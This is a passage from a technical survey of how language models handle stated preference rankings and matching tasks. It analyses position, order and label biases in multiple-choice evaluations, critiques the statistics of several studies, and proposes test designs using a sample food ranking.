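The o3-mini results need some repair before they make sense. As printed, they have the model solving 80% of random-ranking markets with 50 agents a side but none with 20. Another table in the same paper gives 0% and 68% for those two sizes. The numbers fall into place, with one small discrepancy, if the rows list all the random-ranking markets before the shared-ranking ones:

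| Rankings | Agents per side | Men and women | Workers and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 100% | 98% |
| Random | 20 | 68% | 50% |
| Random | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Shared on one side | 10 | 100% | 98% |
| Shared on one side | 20 | 80% | 72% |
| Shared on one side | 50 | 0% | 0% |

In every row where o3-mini solved anything, it did worse with workers and tasks. Each percentage is based on 50 markets, so the fall from 68% to 50% is a fall from 34 solved markets to 25. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Pooling the comparisons within each row, using the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, lowers that figure to about 4%. The results are therefore weak evidence that o3-mini got slightly worse, and they don't establish invariance.

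If accuracy dropped, the new names may not be the cause. In the sample prompts, the task also changes from finding the stable matching that is best for the proposers to finding any stable matching. The letter W stands for the women, who receive proposals, in the original version, but for the workers, who take the men's place, in the new one.

### Lists of up to 200 items

The 2026 study by Hosseini and colleagues used longer lists and tested four models: GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. It focuses on undetermined questions, which a later section covers along with the study's multiple-choice format. For comparison, it also includes questions that a complete, strict ranking settles, 30 for each type and list length.

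All four models answered every retrieval, comparison and ranking question correctly with 50 items. With 100 items, none of them missed more than one question of any type. At 200 items their accuracy fell sharply:

| Model | Item at a given place | Place of a given item | Comparing two items | Ranking four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
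| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first two columns follow the study's own definitions, but one of its captions swaps their names, so it's safer to rely on their combined range of 0.50 to 0.73. The samples are also small. A model that gets 24 out of 30 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and even one that gets all 30 right could have an error rate of around 10%.

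Counting questions broke down sooner. Asked how many of 50 agents prefer one item to another, GPT-5.2 was always exactly right, Gemini 90% of the time and Claude 70%. With 100 agents and 100 items, these figures fell to 40%, 57% and 13%. GPT-OSS never gave a correct total at either size. Claude's 13% sounds dreadful, but a model that judged each agent correctly 98% of the time would do about as badly, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.13. (This assumes that mistakes don't cancel out.)

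The study also gave the models rankings as separate comparisons. With 100 items and 150 stated comparisons, Gemini and Claude correctly answered every question that depended on a chain of length nine. GPT-OSS answered 23% of these correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 17%, though both got every question right when the chain had length three. They tended to stop searching before they found the chain and declare the two items incomparable. A preference for the first-listed item wouldn't produce this error.

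### Following a cue or losing the place

The retrieval questions are the best clue to what goes wrong at 200 items. A question such as "What is this agent's 137th most preferred choice?" offers no options, so a bias toward the first-listed option can't explain a wrong answer. The prompt also contains 200 agents' rankings of 200 items each, or 40,000 entries, so the model has to find the right list before it can find the right place in it.

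Two other results suggest that locating items is the main difficulty. In the 2026 study, letting models write and run code removed the errors that came with longer lists, so the models evidently understood the questions well enough to turn them into code. But this doesn't show how they answer without code, when they have to search the list themselves and could fall back on a cue.

In the 2025 study, Hosseini and colleagues trained three models on 9,000 worked examples of writing out the relevant list with a number beside each name, then looking up the names in the question. On lists of 50, accuracy rose from 47.67% to 75% for the smallest model, from 72.33% to 91% for the next, and from 91.67% to 99% for QwQ-32B. Some of these gains may come from practice at the task, since the study had no comparison group trained without the numbered lists.

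Models can get positions wrong even in lists that don't involve preferences. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested models on lists of 5 to 20 letters or words, mostly without letting them reason first. On 20-item lists, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start, but only 16.1% when naming an item by its place from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last of four letters wrong 27% of the time. Reasoning helped larger models, raising one's accuracy from 63% to 94%, but errors in counting from the end remained common.

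Suppose a tester prints Ana's list from worst to best, changes the heading to match, and asks for her second choice. The correct answer is still rice, but rice is now second from the end. If accuracy drops, the model may have ignored the heading, or it may just be bad at counting backwards. Asking it for the second item from the end of a list with no preferences attached would help distinguish these explanations.

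Zhang and colleagues also plotted the position a model was asked about against the position it gave. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, answers to forward questions were mostly near the correct position. Answers to backward questions clustered at the same few positions regardless of the question, which looks much more like a heuristic. Nobody has published such a plot for the 200-item rankings, though it would be an easy way to analyse the wrong answers.

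Judging by their scores at 200 items, the models seem to fail in different ways. Two random items from a list of 200 are 67 places apart on average, so a model that slightly misjudges places will fail many retrieval questions but still get most comparisons right. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern, scoring about 0.6 on retrieval and 1.00 on comparison. Its lower score on ranking four items fits too, because the closest two of four random items are only about 14 places apart on average.

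Gemini and Claude look more like models that either find the items or guess. If Gemini finds both items 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, it will get 80% of comparisons right. If it also finds all four items 60% of the time when ranking them, and otherwise guesses among the 24 possible orders, it should score 62%, and it scored 63%. The same calculation gives 81% for Claude, which scored 80%. With 30 questions per cell, this agreement could easily be due to chance.

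To help find the cause, a tester could keep the 200-item list and delete the other 199 agents' lists. If accuracy recovers, the problem was either finding the right list or the length of the prompt. A wrong answer that is correct for a neighbouring agent would be more direct evidence that the model used the wrong list. The tester should also ask each comparison question with the items in both orders. A model that picks the first item when it can't work out the answer would show a position effect at 200 items and almost none at 50.

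Neither study reports asking the same preference question with its options in a different order, or breaks accuracy down by an item's place in the list. In the 2026 study, Hosseini and colleagues did shuffle the options when models chose among complete matchings. The closest check in that study presented the same rankings as symbols, as sentences and as a story about someone choosing dishes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS answered all the settled questions correctly in every version. These questions were probably too easy to reveal much, because one pair of items was clearly better than the other and the prompt contained only the relevant agent's list.

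### Later results

Newer models have come out since both studies, and the best of them may no longer fail at 200 items. Later studies that put rankings in the prompt have mostly had models produce complete matchings instead of answering questions about one person's list.

Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, tested six models on 369 problems in which colleges admit 5 to 20 students. The two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS 120B, did far better than the four basic ones, as in the Penn State benchmark. The study also varied the number of places, on the grounds that extra places at certain colleges shouldn't change the correct matching. This is true of a college that turned nobody away, but an extra place at an oversubscribed college can let in a student it would otherwise have rejected. Treating every such change as an invariance test would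 therefore mark some correct answers wrong.

In *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), a language model that received everyone's complete rankings produced matchings with 9.40 blocking pairs on average, while the standard matching procedure produces none. Each blocking pair contradicts two rankings that were in the prompt, but we can't tell from the count whether the model misread those rankings or read them correctly and lost track of the procedure.

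## Changing the order of the options

If Ana's assistant gets one comparison in ten wrong, the order of the options may be part of the reason. To find out, a tester has to ask the same questions with the options in a different order. Some ways of reordering the options detect position effects that others miss.

### Ways to rearrange the options

A question with two options has only two orders, so a *swap* covers both. "Rice or pasta?" becomes "pasta or rice?", and the difference in accuracy shows which position the model favours on balance. But with only two positions, the test can't distinguish a bias towards the first option from a bias against the last.

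A swap isn't enough when there are more than two options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studied models that grade a text by choosing one of several scores, used a set of orders in which each score appears equally often in each place. The simplest set of this kind is a *rotation*. Suppose the question is which of rice, curry, pasta and beans Ana likes best. Repeatedly moving the first food to the end gives four orders in which each food occupies each place once. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of genes, turned 2,710 questions into 9,010 prompts by rotation. It then pooled the scores, which makes the total fairer but, like any averaging over orders, hides the position effect.

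Rotation also usually keeps neighbouring options together and in the same sequence. In the example, rice comes before curry in three of the four orders, so a model that has narrowed the choice to those two foods and takes the earlier one will pick rice 75% of the time. Adding the reverse of each order removes this advantage, because rice then comes before curry in four of the eight orders.

*Full permutation* uses every possible order of the options. This takes 24 prompts for four options and 120 for five, but more than 3.6 million for ten. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, used full permutation on multiple-choice questions from five subjects, which took 24,000 calls to four models.

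Moving only the correct answer requires fewer prompts. The wrong options keep their order while the correct one takes each place in turn, so a question with four options needs only four prompts.

Rotation, full permutation and moving the correct answer can all separate primacy from recency, as long as the tester reports accuracy for each place. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time when the correct food comes first, 82% when it comes second, 81% when it comes third and 85% when it comes last. On the mixture account, its accuracy at place j is r + pⱼ, where r is the probability that it follows the preference relation and pⱼ is the probability that it picks place j regardless. These probabilities add up to 1, so with K places the accuracies add up to Kr + (1 − r), and

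r = (sum of the accuracies − 1) / (K − 1).

Here r = (3.40 − 1)/3 = 0.80. The model picks the first place regardless of which option is there in 12% of its replies, the last in 5%, and the two middle places in 2% and 1%, so it shows both primacy and recency. A tester who compared only the first and last places would find a seven-point primacy effect and miss the recency effect.

### Writing the list from worst to best

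Rankings allow a further test that ordinary multiple-choice questions don't. In Ana's best-to-worst list, rice ranks above pasta and also appears nearer the top of the text, so a model that always picks the upper of two names is always right. The tester can separate rank from position by writing the list from worst to best (beans, pasta, curry, rice, soup) and changing the heading to match. Ana's preferences stay the same, but picking the upper name now gives the wrong answer for every pair.

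Combining this change with a swap of the options gives four prompts, and each positional rule fails on a different two of them. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Rule | Best to worst, "rice or pasta?" | Best to worst, "pasta or rice?" | Worst to best, "rice or pasta?" | Worst to best, "pasta or rice?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the preference relation | rice | rice | rice | rice |
| Take the food nearer the top of the list | rice | rice | **pasta** | **pasta** |
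| Take the food nearer the end of the list | **pasta** | **pasta** | rice | rice |
| Take the first-listed option | rice | **pasta** | rice | **pasta** |
| Take the last-listed option | **pasta** | rice | **pasta** | rice |

If accuracy drops on the worst-to-best list, the pattern of errors helps to explain why. A model that overlooked the heading will reverse every comparison in that prompt and name beans as Ana's favourite. A model with a partial bias toward the name listed higher will get some pairs right and others wrong, and so will a model that is bad at counting from the end of a list.

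If the worst-to-best list labels beans "1", a model may read the number as a rank, so it's better to leave the numbers out or write the true rank beside each food.

The studies in the rest of this section used questions without a given ranking, so they did not test this design. But they show how strongly the order of the options affects current models when a question has a correct answer.

### Results on questions with correct answers

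In 2023 Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the options could greatly change models' scores on multiple-choice questions. Several studies have since examined whether this is still true.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, an American exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Each model saw each question's five options in the original order and in one shuffled order. Accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%, with three questions right only in the original order and two right only in the shuffled order. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, went from 56.7% to 57.5%, even though nearly 30% of its answers changed between right and wrong. It got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 right only in the shuffled order.

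A strong position effect would also have produced the even split between 150 and 158, which Ku takes as a sign that chance, not position, caused the changes. The correct answers are spread over all five positions both before and after the shuffle, so a model that always chose the first option would be right about 20% of the time in each version. It would get about 16% of the questions right only before the shuffle and another 16% right only after it. Comparing accuracy between two random orders therefore can't detect a preference for one position.

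Ku's count of the letters that each model chose is better evidence. None of the models departed significantly from choosing A to E equally often. With 1,037 questions, such a test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a model that picks A regardless of content on one question in twenty. So the small model probably had no strong overall preference for any letter, even though its answers kept changing. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) distinguishes *positional bias*, an overall preference for some positions, from *permutation sensitivity*, any change in a model's predictions when the options move. A model with positional bias must also have permutation sensitivity, but the reverse doesn't hold. Much of the small model's sensitivity may be noise, because when Ku collected five independent replies to each question, it gave the same letter all five times on only 35% of the questions.

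The strongest models make too few mistakes to analyse. Tamba could detect position effects only where a model answered roughly 60% to 95% of the questions correctly, and concludes that finding no effect above that range means "not measurable, not unbiased". This is right about a tilt towards one position, since strong evidence can overwhelm it on every question in the test. It is less right about how often a model ignored the content, because the error rate sets an upper limit on that. GPT-5 was wrong on 1.2% of Ku's questions, and a model that chooses among five options by position alone is wrong four times in five, so on the mixture account GPT-5 did this on at most about 1.5% of questions.

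The same limit applies to tests on rankings. In the 2026 Penn State study, swapping the options could have been informative only with lists of 200 items, where three of the four models got some comparisons wrong. Testing stronger models this way would require longer lists.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions for five of their eight models, all with any built-in thinking mode turned off.

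| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five worked examples | Step by step | Step by step, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Models were generally most accurate when the correct answer came first (a primacy effect). However, the first option was always labelled A, so a bias toward that letter could produce the same result. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models show smaller gaps. This holds when the smallest model is compared with the rest, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen had a larger direct-answer gap than the 8-billion-parameter one (12.1 against 6.6), and GPT-5.2 had the largest gap of all eight models in the last column.

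The pattern depended on what the researchers moved. When they hid the relevant document among 19 others instead, most models did best with it at the beginning or the end, so the same models also showed recency. The gap also varied by language. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The non-English tests used only 1,425 questions, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about two points, but not one of 20. A swap test on English rankings is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant handles options written in Chinese.

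Other work finds a recency effect among the options themselves. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with three that don't reason before answering. The tasks included picking which of two responses people had preferred and answering factual questions with ten options. The table shows accuracy on one dataset of each type, by the position of the correct option.

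| Model | Reasoning model? | Preferred response first | Preferred response last | Chemistry answer first | Chemistry answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| R1-70b | Yes | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

DeepSeek-R1 strongly favoured the later response on the preference pairs, but position made almost no difference to its chemistry answers. DeepSeek-V3 leaned toward the last option on one task and the first on the other, so a position effect measured on one task can't be assumed to hold on another. Wang and colleagues say that reasoning models consistently favour the last option, but in their own results R1-70b did better on another set of preference pairs when the preferred response came first.

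They suggest that reasoning models treat whatever comes later as the more considered conclusion. Their evidence is that the DeepSeek models shifted further toward the later response when they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two. A tester could put the same phrase between "rice" and "pasta", since it contains no information about Ana.

A question about a given ranking has more in common with the chemistry questions than with the human preference pairs, because the model can check its answer against something definite. The preference pairs ask for a judgement of quality, and the two responses may be almost equally good, so a small bias can decide the answer. The difference between the tasks may therefore come from how clear the evidence was.

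### Whether longer reasoning helps

Li and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" cut the average gap across all eight models from 8.0 points to 3.5. They also call models with a thinking mode "nearly immune" to position effects, but their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek-V4 already had little gap left when it worked step by step.

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) appears to find the opposite. In 12 of the 13 combinations of model and test it measured, longer reasoning on a question went with a stronger position effect, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

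Both findings can be true, because they compare different things. Li and colleagues asked the same questions with and without reasoning, while *More Thinking, More Bias* compared questions that received long reasoning with questions that received short reasoning. A model tends to write more when a question is hard for it, and a fixed position bias also affects its answers more on hard questions, so reasoning length and measured bias would rise together even if length had no effect on bias. Controlling for accuracy removes only part of this problem. The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with both findings, because its position-bias score was only 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

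The study also tested for causation by cutting the reasoning off at various points and letting the model continue. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of continuations that moved toward the favoured place rose from 16% at early cut-off points to 32% at late ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only long reasoning can be cut at a late point, so the late group will contain more of the hard questions unless the comparison uses the same questions throughout.

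*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' values distort their numerical estimates. In most models, longer reasoning went with less distortion, but the models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. The length of the reasoning therefore depended partly on the answer the model was heading toward, and the paper warns against concluding that more reasoning prevents bias.

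A better design sets the amount of reasoning in advance and keeps the questions the same. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this for a range of cognitive biases, limiting reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It recorded how many they used and found no model whose bias reliably fell as it reasoned more. Those results aren't specific to option order, but the method would suit rankings well because a program can generate any number of comparisons from lists of the same length and present each one in both orders at every limit.

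### What a changed answer says about the method

Suppose a model names rice when rice comes first and pasta when pasta comes first. Two studies suggest that this pattern is often not enough to conclude that the model chose by position and ignored the ranking.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. Each pair had one proposal from a published paper and a copy with a planted methodological flaw, which usually changed about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder proposal, once in each order. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of its replies but right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so its choice changed with the order on about 46% of pairs. That last rate would be lower on an unfiltered set, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that some models had solved in both orders. When models got only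 one order right, it was often the one with the sound proposal first.

Ebadian and colleagues then checked 8,781 cases in which a model was right in exactly one order, to see whether the correct choice was luck. A second model compared the reasoning behind that choice with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases the reasoning identified the exact flaw and why it mattered, and in nearly all the rest it criticized the altered detail for a different reason. Only eight cases contained no relevant criticism. For Opus 4.6, one of the models most affected by order, the share of exact matches was 92%.

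The check shows that these models read the proposals, but not whether content or position decided their verdicts. A model that leans toward the first proposal and then looks for faults in the second will find the planted flaw whenever the flawed proposal comes second. Ebadian and colleagues quote a model that treated one procedure as a red flag in one order and as a perfect solution in the other, which looks like reasoning that follows from a preference for a position.

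A model's reasoning can show why it chose the wrong option. If the reasoning places rice second and pasta fourth but the model still answers "pasta", it read the ranking correctly and then failed to use it. If the reasoning places pasta second, the model misread the ranking. The tester should read the wrong replies as well as the right ones, since a misreading that appears only when pasta is the first option offered would show that the order of the options affects how the model reads the ranking.

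*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested models' own choices between investments. Changing an investment's position among the options changed the value that a model attached to it, but the model's order of preference stayed fairly stable, so its choice changed only when the model was close to indifferent.

The tilt account predicts this pattern, because a fixed bonus for the option listed first decides only close choices. A high flip rate may therefore reflect many close choices rather than many replies that ignored the content.

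Ana's ranking doesn't show how much she prefers rice to pasta, so it contains no close decisions. If position effects occurred mainly between foods next to each other in the ranking, the model would have to be using some graded measure of how far apart the foods are.

Both studies also suggest ways to look for an order effect when all the answers are correct. A tester with access to a model's *logits*, the scores it gives to possible answers, can check whether they shift with the order, even if the chosen food stays the same. A tester without that access can compare the model's reasoning across the two orders. Ebadian and colleagues found that when the sound proposal came second, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence on pairs they got right in both orders.

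### Causal masking and the claim that order effects are unavoidable

One proposed cause is *causal masking*, which most language models use. These models process text with *attention*, a mechanism that lets each token draw on information from others. Causal masking restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. In "rice or pasta?", the model can use "rice" when it processes "pasta", but not the reverse. This difference could affect which option it chooses.

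We can't tell from masking alone which option benefits, because "rice" can influence more of what follows but "pasta" is closer to the answer. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each of the previous ten words contributed to four older models' predictions of the next word. The most recent words mattered more and more in the later *layers*, or stages of the model's processing. The earliest words got slight extra weight, which mostly faded after the first few layers. The models were reading ordinary text with no options to choose from, but the result is some evidence against any theory that masking always favours what comes first.

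Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, propose just such a theory, and argue that primacy is mathematically inevitable in models of this type. They make three assumptions:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token draws on an earlier one.
- No token draws on a later one.
- The model's output depends on both the content of the tokens and their position.

A token's *positional privilege* is the total attention its position receives from itself and every later position, summed over all layers. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the positions in a four-token text receive 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25 per layer. The first position receives the most because every token can attend to it.

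The proof is meant to show that privilege always falls from each place to the next, but this doesn't follow from the assumptions. It treats later tokens as though they gave equal attention to any two earlier places. With three tokens, the second could give 99% of its attention to itself and 1% to the first, while the third gives 98% to the second and 1% each to the first and itself. The three places then receive 1.02, 1.97 and 0.01 in total. This example satisfies every assumption about attention, yet the second place has nearly twice the privilege of the first.

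The step from privilege to biased answers relies on the third assumption. Wu and colleagues argue that if reversing the input never changed the output, position wouldn't matter, which contradicts the assumption that it does. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also shows only that for some input and some reordering, the probability of some output changes by more than zero. The change could be tiny, and it could favour the last item, because their definition of primacy covers any difference between an order and its reverse. A model that correctly distinguishes "Ana prefers rice to pasta" from "Ana prefers pasta to rice" meets the definition's requirement for a change, even though its output should change in that case.

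Their experiments gave 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, questions in which an irrelevant number pulls the model's estimate toward it, and varied the number's position among eight sentences. The pull changed with position roughly as the theory predicts. But none of these questions asked a model to choose between listed options, so the experiments don't close the gap.

Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer's altered architecture, is a counterexample to a strong reading of the claim. It removes all information about the options' order, and no token uses information from a later one. The third assumption also holds, because the output still depends on word order within each option. Yet swapping rice and pasta can't change the answer.

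Wu and colleagues say that averaging a model's output over every order can correct for position effects without changing the model. They point out that the number of orders grows factorially with the number of items, so exact averaging soon becomes impractical, but a question with two options needs only two prompts. Training can also reduce a position effect. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) collects a model's reasoning when the relevant documents are in favourable places and trains the model to reason the same way when they are elsewhere. Unlike Set-LLM's design, this doesn't guarantee removing the effect entirely.

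## Changing the option labels and item names

Most of the tests in the previous section moved the option texts but not the letters, so the first option was always A and the last of four was always D. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a case where this matters. On 50 multiple-choice questions, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about scientific papers answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times.

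The model might favour the letter D or whichever option comes last, and Chauhan points out that a single ordering can't distinguish the two. Chauhan therefore asked each question three times, with the option texts in their original order, reversed and rotated, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but D was still the last option in all three versions, so the test couldn't show whether the letter or the position was the cause. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation. It moved the correct answer through A, B, C and D and found that some models avoid D, but they could equally be avoiding the last position.

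The 22 D's also make the bias look larger than it was. After the vote, 20 answers were D and only four of the 50 answers were wrong, so at least 16 of the D's were correct. The answer key therefore contained at least 16 D's, while an even key would have 12 or 13. This means the system originally chose D at most six more times than it should have. When the ranking is given, the tester writes the answer key and can balance it.

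### Varying letters and places separately

To separate a label effect from a position effect, a tester has to vary the letters and the places independently. For Ana's question this takes four prompts:

| | Rice is option A | Rice is option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rice comes first** | (A) rice or (B) pasta? | (B) rice or (A) pasta? |
| **Rice comes last** | (B) pasta or (A) rice? | (A) pasta or (B) rice? |

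Ana prefers rice, so a model that always picks the first-listed option is right only in the top row, and one that always picks option A is right only in the left column. Swapping the option texts while leaving the letters in place uses only the top-left and bottom-right prompts, where position and letter change together.

Take the earlier example of a model that is right 96% of the time when the correct food comes first and 78% when it comes last. If the letters were fixed, any of these three patterns could lie behind the figures:

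| Correct food | Place matters | Letter matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, option A | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| First, option B | 96% | 78% | 90% |
| Last, option A | 78% | 96% | 84% |
| Last, option B | 78% | 78% | 78% |

When both position and label matter, average accuracy is 93% with the correct food first and 81% with it last, a position effect of 12 points. It is 90% when the correct food is labelled A and 84% when it is labelled B, a label effect of 6 points. Together, these effects make up the 18-point gap. They can also cancel, so a model that favours the first place and the letter B equally would show no gap if the first option were always labelled A.

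The mixture account extends to this design if the model can also pick option A with probability a and option B with probability b, regardless of the ranking. Its accuracy is then r + f + a in the top-left prompt and r + l + b in the bottom-right one. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the two accuracies add up to 1 + r, as before. So a tester with fixed letters can estimate how often the model uses the ranking, but can't tell what it uses the rest of the time.

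The other two prompts give a second estimate of r, which should match the first if the mixture account is right. In the last column, 0.90 + 0.84 − 1 and 0.96 + 0.78 − 1 both equal 0.74. The estimates differ under the tilt account. If place and letter contribute equally to the tilt, they cancel in the top-right and bottom-left prompts, and accuracy is about 90% in each. The formula then gives 0.79 instead of 0.74. Detecting a difference that small would take about a thousand questions.

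With four options, rotating the letters and the texts separately produces 16 prompts, and the correct food appears once with each combination of position and letter. However, a list labeled C, D, A, B looks odd, which may itself cause mistakes.

### Letters or places: the dispute since 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) attributed the order effects they found partly to position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) that the letters labelling the options were mainly responsible. They tested 20 models on three sets of questions. For each letter, they calculated a model's accuracy on the questions where that letter was the correct answer, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of these accuracies.

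For GPT-3.5-turbo on the MMLU exam questions, the measure was 5.5 points. Putting the option letters in random order lowered it to 5.1, while removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0.

The result with random letters is better evidence than the result without letters. If the model had only favoured certain positions, the random order would have spread its errors evenly over the letters. The random order did lower GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by about three points. Removing the letters also forces the model to produce a whole option instead of a single letter, and for the open-weight models it meant comparing the probabilities of entire texts. Without letters, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B became slightly more biased on two of the three sets, as one would expect if their letter and position preferences had been cancelling each other.

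Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling with 11 models. The change in bias varied so much between models that they judged the evidence inconclusive. They also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter, because a model might choose "A" for being first in the alphabet as well as for being common. Bias changed unpredictably when they shuffled only the symbols and when they shuffled only the texts, and they concluded that they could not measure how much each source contributed.

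Some of that unpredictability is probably chance. The rare-symbol test used three subjects with 100 questions each, or about 75 questions per symbol. At the accuracy of these models, mostly between 30% and 45%, even an unbiased model would show a standard deviation of about five points. On the full set of questions, the new symbols also lowered every model's accuracy, and most models became more biased.

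Newer results haven't settled the question, because Li and colleagues also kept the option letters in place. They suspect that worked examples can add their own bias when some letters are correct more often than others, so a tester who includes examples should make each letter correct equally often.

### Estimating the pull of each letter

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a way to measure a model's leaning towards each letter without knowing any correct answers. They call this leaning a *prior* because the model has it before considering the options. The method assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to its prior for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option beside it.

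Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.96 on "(A) rice or (B) pasta?" and 0.22 on "(A) pasta or (B) rice?". The odds on A are 24 to 1 in the first version and 0.28 to 1 in the second. Multiplying them cancels the model's preference between the foods, because rice is A in one version and B in the other, and leaves the square of the prior odds on A. The prior odds are therefore 2.6 to 1, a probability of 0.72. Dividing them out of either version gives odds of 9.2 to 1 on rice, a probability of 0.90.

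With more options, the method averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over all the rotations, which pair every letter with every option once, and then converts the averages back into probabilities. To save effort, the researchers estimated the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applied it to the rest. This worked reasonably well even across subjects, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

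For two options, this is the tilt account with a logistic curve, since the prior adds a fixed amount to the log odds. It doesn't describe a model that ignores the ranking on some replies and follows it on others. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their prior includes any preference for places, because A always came first. The four-prompt grid separates the effects of letter and place. Averaging the log odds on A over all four prompts isolates the effect of the letter, because A comes first in two of them and last in the other two. Averaging the log odds on the first-listed option isolates the effect of place in the same way.

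The method requires the model's probabilities. The researchers couldn't get these for GPT-3.5-turbo, so they sampled 100 answers instead. A reasoning model would need similar sampling, because its reasoning usually determines the answer letter before the model writes it.

### Leaving the letters out

A tester can avoid label effects by asking "Does Ana prefer rice or pasta?" and having the model reply with the food. The 2023 study advised against removing letters because accuracy usually fell, but it attributed the fall to comparing the probabilities of whole answer texts. GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote out its choice, scored 66.7% without letters and 67.2% with them on MMLU, and 84.9% without letters and 84.3% with them on a set of science questions.

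Position effects can remain when the letters are removed, and in one related task they got stronger. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. With letters, Llama models often favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models used B and C most. Without letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first place across models. A tester who has a model write the questions should therefore let a program decide where the correct option goes. The result doesn't show that models choose the first option more often when they answer questions without letters, because the study only covered writing them.

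### Arbitrary choices and determined ones

The most useful evidence on labels comes from Satla and Nagaraj, whose study covered 59 model versions and several kinds of label. They tested models both when any option was acceptable and when one was correct. In the first case, for example, one model nearly always chose the code RV and another always chose the first-listed code.

Models often preferred particular labels when the choice was arbitrary. With four labels, the favourite was chosen 54% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. Choices were significantly uneven in 743 of 1,053 combinations of model, task and label set, including 55% of those with codes such as ZK, 79% with ordered labels such as A1, and 78% with familiar words. Position also affected choices, but not always in the same direction. Out of 711 combinations, models chose the first option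 too often in 266 and too rarely in 211.

Satla and Nagaraj then gave each option a score and asked the models to choose the option with the highest. Accuracy averaged 93% across the 24 versions with enough usable replies, and 88% under a looser rule that admitted 40 versions. Grok 3, which had always taken the first-listed code, chose the highest score in 495 of 496 replies. Command R Plus, which had chosen the word "risky" in 47 of 49 arbitrary choices, chose the highest score in only 408 of 497.

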